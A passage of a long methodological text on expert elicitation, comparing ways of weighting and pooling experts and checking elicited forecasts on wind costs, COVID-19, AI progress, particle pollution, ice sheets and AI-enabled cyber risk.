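This is strong evidence that experts differ consistently within a set of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes the view that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting, but that doesn't follow. Even if experts differ, ten questions may be too few to measure the differences well, and errors in the weights can then make performance weighting worse than equal weighting. Only a test on other questions, such as cross-validation, can settle which method is better.

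Shuffling also can't show that the differences between experts carry over to the target questions. An expert who habitually gives narrow intervals will probably do so on the targets too, and then deserves a low weight. But if all the seed questions concern a single year, as in the Great Lakes study, an expert who misjudged that year may look consistently bad without being worse at anything else. Held-back seed questions share this weakness, since they usually come from the same subject and session as the training questions. When the targets concern the distant future or a world that never existed, the evidence that the differences carry over is indirect.

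### Reputation, citations and averaged quantiles

Seed questions take a lot of work to prepare, so analysts have tried easier ways to set weights, such as having experts rate each other. In six panels that Mark Burgman and colleagues reviewed, these ratings correlated with years of experience and number of publications but not with performance on questions with known answers. Willy Aspinall and Cooke also found that peer rankings didn't match performance rankings well. Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* reports that weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them sometimes produced pools with "unacceptably low" accuracy. There are only a few such studies, but none supports using reputation when seed questions are unavailable, so equal weights are the safer choice.

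Averaging quantiles needs no seed questions either. In 32 of the 33 studies it gave more informative distributions than the equal-weight linear pool, but its accuracy score was below 0.05 in 18 studies and below 0.0001 in four, while the linear pool's score never fell below 0.04. The linear pool had the better combined score in 23 studies, and the performance-weighted pool beat the quantile average in 30. Quantile averaging does well when experts disagree because each knows a different part of the truth, but the experts in these panels evidently disagreed more often because some were wrong.

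Averaging experts' medians can mislead even someone who wants only a best estimate. In an elicitation at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The average of their medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up. The correct answer was 200, and the medians of both the equal-weight and performance-weighted linear pools were close to it. Over 570 such questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for whole distributions and pooling them. Performance weighting improved on equal weighting by about 13%, measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

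### Ecologists' comparison

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues belong to the school that developed IDEA, which normally weights experts equally. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* uses the second-round answers of 58 experts to 13 questions about future surveys of the Great Barrier Reef, such as the percentage of coral found bleached at a particular reef. The team had randomly assigned the experts to eight groups. The experts answered by email and stated their own confidence levels, so the team first had to rescale every interval to 90% confidence.

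| Method | Median accuracy score of the eight groups | Median combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged quantiles | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Performance weights, the same for every question | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Performance weights that vary by question | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The performance-weighted pools were no more accurate than the equal-weight pools, but they were narrower by about 10% of the range that the experts' answers covered. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and warn that it isn't guaranteed. For some groups, performance weighting gave best estimates further from the truth than the median individual's. The test used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. All eight groups also answered the same 13 questions, so their results aren't eight independent trials.

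The true answer to two of the questions was zero. The Classical Model's software needs three different quantiles, so the team had replaced experts' zeros with tiny positive numbers, and the software then counted the true value of zero as a miss. After a correction, the median accuracy score of every method except quantile averaging rose above 0.53. This change, caused by how the software handles ties, is larger than any difference between equal and performance weights.

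### SHELF against the Classical Model

Comparisons of weights leave out SHELF. Williams and colleagues compared it directly with the Classical Model, using an elicitation for a clinical trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The trial's planners needed distributions for quantities such as the share of patients whose disease the new test would detect six months before the existing one.

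Three consultant neurologists and neurophysiologists took part, two of whom had helped write the trial's grant application. Each first answered ten seed questions and the target questions alone, through an online app. They then met with facilitators and agreed on a SHELF distribution for every question, including the seeds. For each seed question, the analysts set the Classical Model's weights from the other nine. They used the squared error, which measures how far the median is from the true answer, and the logarithmic and quadratic scores, which depend on the whole distribution.

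| Score | SHELF | Classical Model | Equal weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (lower is better) | 18.8 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 2939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic (lower is better) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
| Quadratic (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

SHELF did best on the two scores for whole distributions, and the Classical Model had the best medians. The clearest result is that all three ways of combining the experts' judgments beat every single expert on those two scores. The gaps between the three are small for a test with ten questions and three experts, and Williams and colleagues don't estimate how much of them could be due to chance. The squared errors are in each question's own units, so questions with large numbers count for more.

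The design also helped SHELF in two ways. First, the experts had been unsure what some of the quantities meant when they answered alone, and the facilitators explained them at the meeting. The SHELF distributions were given after this explanation, while the Classical Model had to use the earlier answers. In a normal Classical Model study, an interviewer would have been present to clear up such confusion. Second, the analysts set the weights by leaving out one question at a time, which Cooke considers biased against his method. However, meeting to clear up misunderstandings is part of what SHELF offers, and a Classical Model study that used the second-round answers would have benefited from it too.

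For the trial's own quantities, the Classical Model gave Expert 1 no weight and split the weight 52 to 48 between the other two. SHELF's distributions were again narrower than the pooled ones. For one quantity on which the three experts had disagreed widely, the pooled distributions stayed vague, while the SHELF group agreed on a single peak close to one expert's original answer. The group's greater confidence may come from what the experts learned from one another or from a wish to agree, and the seed questions can't show which.

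## How elicited forecasts compared with what happened

Held-back seed questions test experts on quantities that an analyst chose because the answers were available. A more direct test is to compare forecasts with the quantity the client wanted, once its value is known. That value rarely becomes known, but it has for a few sets of forecasts, on energy costs, COVID-19 and progress in AI. Many of these forecasts came from online surveys without a facilitator, so they test experts' largely unaided judgement more than they test SHELF or the Classical Model.

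### Wind power after 2015

In 2015 a team led by Ryan Wiser at the US Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory sent an online questionnaire to 482 wind specialists, and 163 replied. They estimated the levelised cost of energy, which is the lowest price per megawatt-hour at which a typical project covers its costs and pays its lenders and owners. For 2020, 2030 and 2050, each expert gave a median and an 80% credible interval, with a 10% chance that the cost would be below the interval and a 10% chance that it would be above.

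Wind energy experts surveyed in 2015 gave a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 40% between 2014 and 2030 (Berkeley Lab, 2016). By 2019, the cost of onshore wind had already fallen by 28–36% and that of offshore wind by 28–49%, depending on the estimate. These costs were below the low end of the 80% interval for the vast majority of the experts. Berkeley Lab wrote in *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) that virtually all other forecasts from that time were wrong too.

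The forecasts missed badly, but this amounts to one or two independent misses rather than 163, because the experts relied on much the same studies and were surprised by the same thing.

The team had also told the experts to assume no change in interest rates or steel prices, and both then fell. Correcting for this closes only a small part of the gap, equal to perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Other likely causes are auctions, which forced developers to compete on price, and larger turbines. The experts had named larger turbines as the most important source of savings but still underestimated how fast turbines would grow. They expected the typical onshore turbine in North America to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030. It had reached 2.5 by 2019, 44% of the expected growth in 31% of the time.

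The more accurate experts on offshore wind tended to be those the team had identified beforehand as leading experts. On onshore wind, they tended to be those who knew whole systems and several regions. The type of employer made no difference. The more accurate experts also forecast lower costs and left a wider gap between their median and low values, but both were bound to help in years when costs fell steeply.

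The team repeated the survey in 2020, and 140 of 645 people replied. The 2015 form had shown experts a default figure for the current cost, which may have anchored their answers, so this time the experts had to supply their own. The 2020 panel expected wind power in 2050 to cost about half what the 2015 panel had expected. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy*, found almost no overlap between the middle halves of the two panels' estimates. The spread of the 2015 estimates was therefore a very poor measure of the uncertainty.

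Costs then stopped falling as steadily. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, pointed to failed procurements and cancelled offshore projects in the UK and the US, and to moderate cost increases for solar and onshore wind. It blamed planners who had stuck rigidly to a single forecast. The high-cost estimates in the 2020 survey had allowed for near-term increases, so planners who used the whole distribution had some warning.

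### Experts against trend lines

Analysts can also forecast costs by extending past trends. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C = C₀ (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is the total capacity built so far, C₀ is the cost when that total was x₀, and b sets how fast cost falls. The fractional fall in cost each time x doubles, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). Under Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

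Wright's law would also have underestimated how much wind costs fell after the 2015 forecasts. The learning rates that Wiser's team calculated imply that total onshore capacity grew by about 70% from 2014 to 2019, or three-quarters of a doubling. At the historical learning rate of 10–20% per doubling, onshore costs would have fallen by 8–15%, less than half of the actual fall. Offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would have predicted a further rise. The experts correctly expected offshore costs to start falling but underestimated how fast they would fall.

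Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past expert forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They did the same for the forecasts that four models would have given from the same period. The models' 5–95% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, adds that the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods overestimated the 2019 cost in five of six cases.

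This evidence favours models over elicitation, but the six technologies are not six independent tests, because the same policies and markets affected several of them at once. Some elicited ranges contained the actual outcome, and the team does not claim that models are better in general. Models also need past cost data, which new technologies lack.

Much of the models' advantage probably came from their wider ranges. When Meng and colleagues forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, the elicited ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. A statistical model can base the width of its range on how erratic past costs have been, whereas an expert has to imagine what surprises might occur.

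Newer projections have the same bias in a milder form. *Are we too pessimistic* (Vatankhah Ghadim et al., 2025) compared more than 40 studies of solar power, wind power and batteries. Most of the projected costs for 2050 were close to costs already observed.

Another approach is to ask experts about features of a technology that they can observe. Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customising they need, then matched the ratings to learning rates from past technologies. The resulting cost ranges overlapped by 83–100% with actual costs for concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026). This is encouraging, but the check was made after the actual costs were known, and an expert who knows that solar panels became cheap may be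 more inclined to rate them as simple.

### The first year of COVID-19

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four forecasts about COVID-19 (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). They recruited the experts through social media. Most were statisticians or mathematical modellers, but the group also included 35 clinicians, 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. For each forecast, everyone gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

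| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Public's ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

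Of the experts' 402 ranges, 175 contained the outcome, or 44% instead of the intended 75%. If the experts' errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the ranges would have needed to be about twice as wide to reach 75%.

The experts still knew much more than the public. Their median forecasts for deaths and infections imply 7.5 deaths per 1,000 infections, close to the 9.5 they gave when asked for the rate directly. The public's medians imply 80 per 1,000, twice the rate they gave directly. Even the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test gave ranges that contained the outcome only 10–27% of the time.

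Recchia and colleagues also built a linear pool for each group and scored it with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. For a single number, the score is the distance from the true value. For a distribution, it also takes account of how the probability is spread. On UK deaths, the experts' pool scored about 24,300 and the numerate public's about 31,300. The experts' median of 30,000 would have scored 45,346 on its own, so stating and pooling the uncertainty made up for some of the error in the best estimates.

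Only the death count in the table comes directly from records. The fatality rates are estimates based on work at Imperial College London, and the infection figure is the death count divided by the UK rate. An error in that rate would affect two rows.

Specialist modellers also badly underestimated reported COVID-19 cases early in the pandemic. On 16 and 17 March 2020, 18 American experts in infectious disease modelling forecast the number of reported US cases on 29 March. Their pooled 80% interval was 10,500 to 81,500. The outcome was 139,061, higher than the largest number that 15 of the 18 considered possible. The panel's 80% interval for US deaths by the end of the year did contain the eventual 379,705, because the experts allowed for much more uncertainty over the longer period and their interval extended to 1.2 million.

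In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, forecasters predicted too many deaths. Only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number, and four of the seven best-case predictions were too high. It would therefore be wrong to shift every epidemic forecast upwards because of COVID-19.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts on AI and other possible sources of catastrophe, and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions were about how well AI systems would do on standard tests by mid-2025. The institute later calculated how much probability each group had given to results at least as good as the actual ones.

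| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. They had developed their skill mainly on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is often accurate, and that habit may have hurt them with a technology that was improving quickly. The same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so the results are stronger evidence of one large misjudgement than of a general difference in skill.

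### Physicists' error bars

Physicists can be overconfident about their measurements too. Morgan shows a graph of the speed of light redrawn from a 1986 paper by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff. From 1930, physicists published recommended values with intervals presumably meant to cover systematic errors, which are faults in the apparatus or method that affect every reading alike. For over two decades, these intervals did not contain the value accepted today. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4, but the accepted value is 299,792.

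Henrion and Fischhoff found the same overconfidence in the recommended values of several other constants. A regulator who rejects an elicited distribution as too narrow should therefore not assume that a laboratory's error bar is wide enough. The physicists had an advantage over the wind experts of 2015 because other laboratories could remeasure the same constant with better instruments.

### What goes with a good record

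Feedback is one of the clearest differences between well-calibrated forecasters and others, as the good calibration of weather forecasters suggests. In a talk that the World Economic Forum (2015) published, an organiser of a large forecasting tournament described recruiting thousands of people, giving them new questions every two weeks and letting them update their forecasts. A one-hour course in probability, working in teams and grouping the best performers together all improved predictions.

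*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce* tested how well experts and trainees could forecast whether laboratory findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The experts generally did no better than the trainees, and they were more overconfident about studies they knew well. One explanation is that they focused on the details of each experiment and neglected how often such experiments replicate.

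Incentives can also affect how confident experts are. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts, who were underconfident, perhaps because their superiors held them to account. They also cite Philip Tetlock's finding that the experts whom journalists interviewed and governments consulted most often were more overconfident. A well-known forecaster is therefore not necessarily a good choice for a panel.

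Fye (2013) examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts with quantitative methods or shorter horizons were more accurate. But the American modellers' forecast for 29 March 2020 shows that even a two-week forecast can be inaccurate when cases double every few days.

The worst misses came when a trend changed speed, often because people changed their behaviour. Governments, for example, replaced fixed payments for wind power with auctions, and closed and reopened schools during the pandemic. These cases fit well with Morgan's doubt about predictive expertise on human behaviour. One proposal is to have technical specialists work in rounds with people who understand public policy and how technologies spread. Such a panel might have considered auctions in 2015, but it might still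 have misjudged their effect.

### Language models as forecasters

Bots built on language models have recently caught up with professional forecasters on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professionals with the ten best bots. From May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

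A team that needs a forecast of an event a few months away can reasonably consult a good bot, but this does not establish that bots give good distributions for the toxicity of a chemical or the cost of wind power in 2050. Forecasting contests also do not test how well a model states a credible interval for a fact. Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked language models for 99% intervals on estimation questions with known answers. On average, the intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time, about as often as people's intervals did in the worst laboratory studies. Widening the intervals by an amount learned from other questions raised this to 99%. Current models may need less correction, but analysts would have to test them to find out.

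In *AutoElicit*, Capstick and colleagues (2025) used language models to supply prior distributions. They asked a language model, in many different wordings, for the likely effect of each input in a predictive model, then combined the answers. When data were scarce, the predictive models made smaller errors with these priors than with uninformative ones. For a model that predicted urinary tract infections among people with dementia from sensor recordings, the priors saved over six months of labelling work.

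These language-model results are easy to overrate for two reasons. The answer to a test question may have been in a model's training data, so a fair test needs questions that were settled after training. A hundred answers from one model are also much less independent than the answers of a hundred experts. They come from the same training and mostly share the same mistakes, so averaging them removes little of the error. Even different models are trained on largely the same texts.

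### When the answer never arrives

Many questions put to experts, such as what the Great Lakes would be like without zebra mussels, will never have a known answer. Past outcomes can still show how much to widen the intervals experts give for such questions. Given how the 2020 ranges turned out, an analyst could reasonably double the width of 75% ranges elicited from epidemiologists in the early weeks of a new outbreak. Applying the same factor to an ecologist's judgement about mussels would be a guess.

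A good short-term record is limited evidence that someone's forecasts about the distant future are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on its early questions and their views of long-run catastrophic risk, so that accuracy does not settle which of those views to trust. Language models have the same problem, because developers and users can correct a model's errors only on questions that resolve.

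Designers can test a panel early by eliciting some quantities that will be known before its long-range forecasts can be checked. The wind surveys asked about turbine size and about costs within five years as well as for 2050. By 2019 the 2015 panel had proved wrong about both turbine size and costs, which gave planners a reason to distrust its 2050 figures three decades before those could be checked.

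## Elicited distributions in public policy: particle pollution, ice sheets and AI risk

Governments often have to decide before anyone can check a forecast. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan says elicitation can be a valuable addition to other evidence for public policy if there are people who can predict the subject and the interviewer works against their unavoidable biases. He also says the results can't replace research.

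Air pollution, melting ice sheets and AI-assisted cyberattacks meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### Deaths from fine particles

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, and people breathe them in from sources such as diesel engines and power plants. When EPA proposes a major rule to reduce them, it publishes an analysis of costs and benefits. In its large studies of the Clean Air Act, avoided deaths made up 85 to 95% of the benefits in dollars. The total benefit therefore depends heavily on the percentage by which adult deaths fall when the annual average concentration falls by one microgram per cubic metre. In a region where a million adults die each year, a 1% fall means 10,000 fewer deaths a year.

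Epidemiologists had estimated this number by following large groups of people in cleaner and dirtier cities for many years. Their confidence intervals covered only sampling error, leaving out the chance that something else about dirty cities causes the deaths, that researchers had mismeasured what people breathed, or that the harm stops at low concentrations. In 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that EPA describe such uncertainties with probability distributions, using formal elicitation where data were limited or conflicting.

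EPA began with a pilot in which the consultancy Industrial Economics interviewed five experts for six to eight hours each. Their medians ranged from about zero to 0.7%, according to Industrial Economics' *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2004), and all five gave at least a 5% probability that the particles cause no deaths. Three experts assumed that each microgram has the same proportional effect at any concentration. One thought particles were harmless below a threshold, most likely 12 micrograms but possibly anywhere from 4 to 15. The fifth thought the effect shrank as the air got cleaner, and gave separate distributions for four concentrations.

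The consultants reduced the last two experts' more complicated answers to a single average effect, then averaged the five experts' distributions with equal weights. They warned against using the combined distribution directly in policy analysis. They preferred to calculate a rule's benefits separately with each expert's distribution and then pool the results.

Outside reviewers objected to the averaging too. Mansfield (2004), in *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*, summarised their comments for EPA. The reviewers considered the study defensible, at least as a pilot. But one reviewer, Christopher Frey, pointed out that an average of the experts' values may be an answer that none of them would accept, and may not capture the range of their views. He recommended a mixture of the distributions (the linear pool) instead. Several reviewers preferred not to combine the experts at all.

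The reviewers also found that some experts seemed to have given a central estimate before the extremes, which can cause anchoring, and that the experts had never met as a group. One reviewer worried that two of the five might have narrowed the range of views because they worked at the same institution and had collaborated on an influential study. Nobody had scored the experts because EPA could not construct a suitable seed question.

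Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes the full study, which corrected several of these faults. The study's twelve experts were eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and a medical researcher. The consultants chose them through nominations by other scientists, to limit the influence of the analysts and the agency. Morgan usually selects experts from his own reading of the literature instead, looking for people who together hold all the major views in a field.

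The twelve experts met in January 2006 to discuss the evidence and the questions. Each then gave five quantiles in an interview of about eight hours, adjusting them while watching the resulting curve on a screen. In June they met again and saw everyone's answers, with names removed. They could then revise their own answers in private if they explained why. Four changed something, but only one of them changed his quantiles, and the results barely changed.

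| | Pilot, 2004 | Full study, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5 | 12 |
| Range of the experts' medians | About 0 to 0.7% | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| Probability that particles cause deaths | 95% or less for every expert | 90% or more for ten experts, 70% and 35% for the others |
| Experts who included a threshold | 2, one of them as a practical limit on what anyone could observe | 1, who gave it a 50% chance |
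| Meetings of the group | None | One before and one after the interviews |

The lowest median in 2006 equalled the highest in the 2004 pilot. The questions differed slightly, since the pilot left out accidental deaths and asked about short-term and long-term exposure separately. The consultants attribute the change mostly to new research, including a follow-up of one of the main studies, though the different panel may also have mattered. The change fits Morgan's view that elicitation depends on research, and it shows how quickly an elicited distribution can go out of date.

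Five experts included their doubt about causation in their distributions, while seven gave distributions that assumed particles do cause deaths and stated the probability of causation separately. The most sceptical expert put that probability at 35%. Including his doubt in his distribution places 65% of the probability at zero, which lowers his median to zero and his mean to 35% of its earlier value. A cost-benefit analysis based on his mean would therefore still show some benefit from a rule, whereas one based on his median would show none.

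Almost all of the experts' distributions were wider than the confidence intervals of the most influential studies, which the consultants took as a sign of success. The distributions should have been wider, since those intervals covered only sampling error, but without seed questions nobody could tell whether they were wide enough. No single expert shifted the pooled result of a simplified benefits analysis by more than 8%.

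### From the elicitation to the 2026 turbine rule

Roman and colleagues published the results in 2008 as *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*. The same year, EPA used the experts' distributions and published epidemiology to value a new ozone standard, because the measures that reduce ozone also reduce particles. Its estimates ranged from $3.6 billion to $16 billion a year. EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) included the elicitation alongside an American Heart Association statement and the agency's own scientific assessment.

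Researchers outside the agency also used the judgements. Krutilla, Good and Graham (2015), in *Uncertainty in the Cost-Effectiveness of Federal Air Quality Regulations*, combined them with their own estimates of compliance costs to produce probability distributions for the cost-effectiveness of nine EPA rules. They took the agency's forecasts of emission reductions as given, so their distributions don't account for error in those forecasts.

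In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule on gas turbines. The 2024 proposal for the rule estimated up to $670 million in long-term health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, but the final rule had no such estimate. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) argues that past practice gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen and the effects have become more uncertain.

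An EPA spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that leaving out a dollar value does not mean ignoring the effect on health. The agency said it would resume assigning dollar values when updated models meet "rigorous" standards. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from Resources for the Future, an economics research institute in Washington, disputes the agency's reasoning and defends the peer-reviewed methods that EPA had used for decades.

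The 2006 panel offers some support for EPA's point about clean air. One expert gave a 99% probability that particles cause deaths at 18 micrograms per cubic metre but only 75% at 7 micrograms. The expert who allowed for a threshold put the chance of one between 5 and 10 micrograms at 10%. But eight of the twelve gave the same distribution at both concentrations, and the others mostly made modest adjustments. These answers would justify a wider distribution of benefits in clean air, and perhaps a lower mean, but not leaving the benefit out of the dollar total, which has the same effect on the sum as valuing it at zero.

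The experts gave those answers twenty years ago, and the evidence has changed since. EPA designed the elicitation to express uncertainty in its estimates. If it thinks the old estimates were too precise, it could repeat the elicitation with a new panel and ask specifically about today's concentrations.

### How much the ice sheets will raise the sea

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica hold enough water to raise the sea by about 65 metres. Computer models can estimate fairly well how much snow will fall on them and how much ice will melt at the surface. It is much harder to predict how fast glaciers will slide into the sea, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) left rapid changes in that flow out of its 2007 projections. Engineers who design sea walls still need an estimate of the worst plausible case.

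In 2013 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published an elicitation on how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. They asked about a dozen ice-sheet specialists for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles and combined the answers with the Classical Model. The pooled median was 29 centimetres, much more than the IPCC had projected in 2007, and the 95% quantile was 84 centimetres. Together with the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of smaller glaciers, these estimates implied a realistic risk of a total rise of more than a metre. The experts were undecided whether the recent loss of ice was a lasting trend or natural variation.

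Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal, two Dutch climate scientists, reanalysed the same answers in 2015. They argued that the experts had disagreed strongly and that an analysis should show this disagreement rather than hide it in a pooled curve. Their method was less sensitive to outlying experts and gave a high-end contribution of 53 centimetres, with the middle half of expert opinion ranging from 38 to 77. They also showed that the figure of 84 centimetres depended on the shape and minimum of the fitted distributions, which nobody had asked the experts about.

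A simple example shows how two careful methods can produce such different upper figures. Suppose four experts put their 95% quantiles at 40 centimetres, and a fifth expects about 100. With equal weights, the fifth expert's distribution makes up 20% of the pool, so a 5% chance in the pool corresponds to a 25% chance in his distribution. The pool's 95% quantile is therefore at his upper quartile, above 100 centimetres, while the median of the five experts' 95% quantiles is 40.

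The figure of 40 is what a typical expert considers an extreme outcome. The higher, pooled figure allows for the chance that the dissenter is right. That chance matters to someone building a storm barrier, so I would not use the typical expert's figure there. But the pooled figure depends heavily on one person, and the analyst should tell the client so.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied in 2016, clarifying how their evaluation worked and examining the critics' alternative. The record of past panels supports their case for weighting experts, since averages that smooth over disagreement have often proved overconfident. But better weighting doesn't remove the influence of a fitted shape that the experts never saw, so the record doesn't help them on that point.

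Bamber, Aspinall, Cooke and two American climate scientists published a larger study in 2019, based on expert meetings held in the US and Europe the year before. For each ice sheet, the experts judged separate processes, such as snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea, and how these would vary together. Including those links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The table gives the results for 2100 in centimetres.

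| Warming | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 95% quantile | Total sea-level rise, median | Total, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 | 81 | 69 | 36 to 126 |
| 5 °C | 51 | 178 | 111 | 62 to 238 |

Under the higher warming, the 95% quantile for sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres by 2200. The team concluded that experts had become less certain since the IPCC's 2013 report, mainly because of doubts about how the ice flows. More research had widened the distribution for ice sheets, whereas on particle pollution it had made experts surer that the effect was real.

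The long upper tail is a more reliable finding than the figure of 178, because this panel's weights were so unstable in cross-validation. The seed questions were also about quantities that researchers had already measured, whereas nobody has measured an ice sheet's response to 5 °C of warming.

The IPCC took a middle position in its 2021 report, which gave two projections of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. The main projection included only processes in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence, and its likely range was 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The second, labelled "low confidence", also drew on the elicitation and on a model of collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs, and its range extended to 1.60 metres. In the report's summary for governments, the IPCC warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out.

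The elicitation therefore influenced official advice without changing the headline range. A planner who can raise a sea wall later can work from the main projection, while one siting a nuclear power station has reason to consider the second projection. This seems a sensible use of a distribution whose tail nobody can check for decades. Volcanologists can expect quicker feedback. Cooke and colleagues describe the Classical Model as a key aid to decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, which they date from 1995 to 2018.

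### From AI test scores to cyberattacks

AI companies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to measure what their models can do. A high score on hacking tasks suggests that a model could help criminals, but a regulator can't tell from the score how many more attacks will succeed. SaferAI, a non-profit, has tried to estimate this through expert elicitation.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a two-hour online pilot. They asked experts about one step in an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware after tricking an employee into giving it access. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI. The experts saw five tasks from the Cybench benchmark in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimated the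 group's chance of success if it had a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

The experts worked in two groups, with the same materials and procedure. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read about it and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The fourth task had taken the fastest human team about four hours. For that task, Murray and colleagues report these estimates from the five experts who were still taking part and had understood the question as intended.

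| | First answers | Answers after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion reduced disagreement within each group, but the two groups ended up about 25 percentage points apart. Group A thought that a model able to solve such hard problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that isolated puzzles are a poor guide to real malware, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Either group might have changed its estimates if it had heard the other's arguments.

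An analyst who had interviewed only group B would have reported close agreement on a small effect. O'Hagan's workforce panel left open whether another five experts would have reached the same answer. Here, a second group reached a different one. Five people are far too few to show how often groups differ. The short discussions and the different people in each group may both have contributed to the difference.

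The combined estimates were a 30 to 35% chance of success with the models of that time, and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Some participants felt that the order of the tasks pushed them to raise their answer each time. Several also asked how well defended the company was and how long the criminals had, details that even a clairvoyant would have needed to answer the question.

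### A full model of the risk

In December 2025 the team published a complete procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack into four factors:

damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to $101 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who overstates each factor by half overstates the total about fivefold.

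The procedure has six steps. The analysts choose attack scenarios, break them into factors, estimate each factor for attacks without AI, and pick benchmarks that seem relevant. Experts then use the IDEA protocol to estimate each factor, with a range, for a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a simulation combines the factors, drawing all of them from one expert's estimates in each run.

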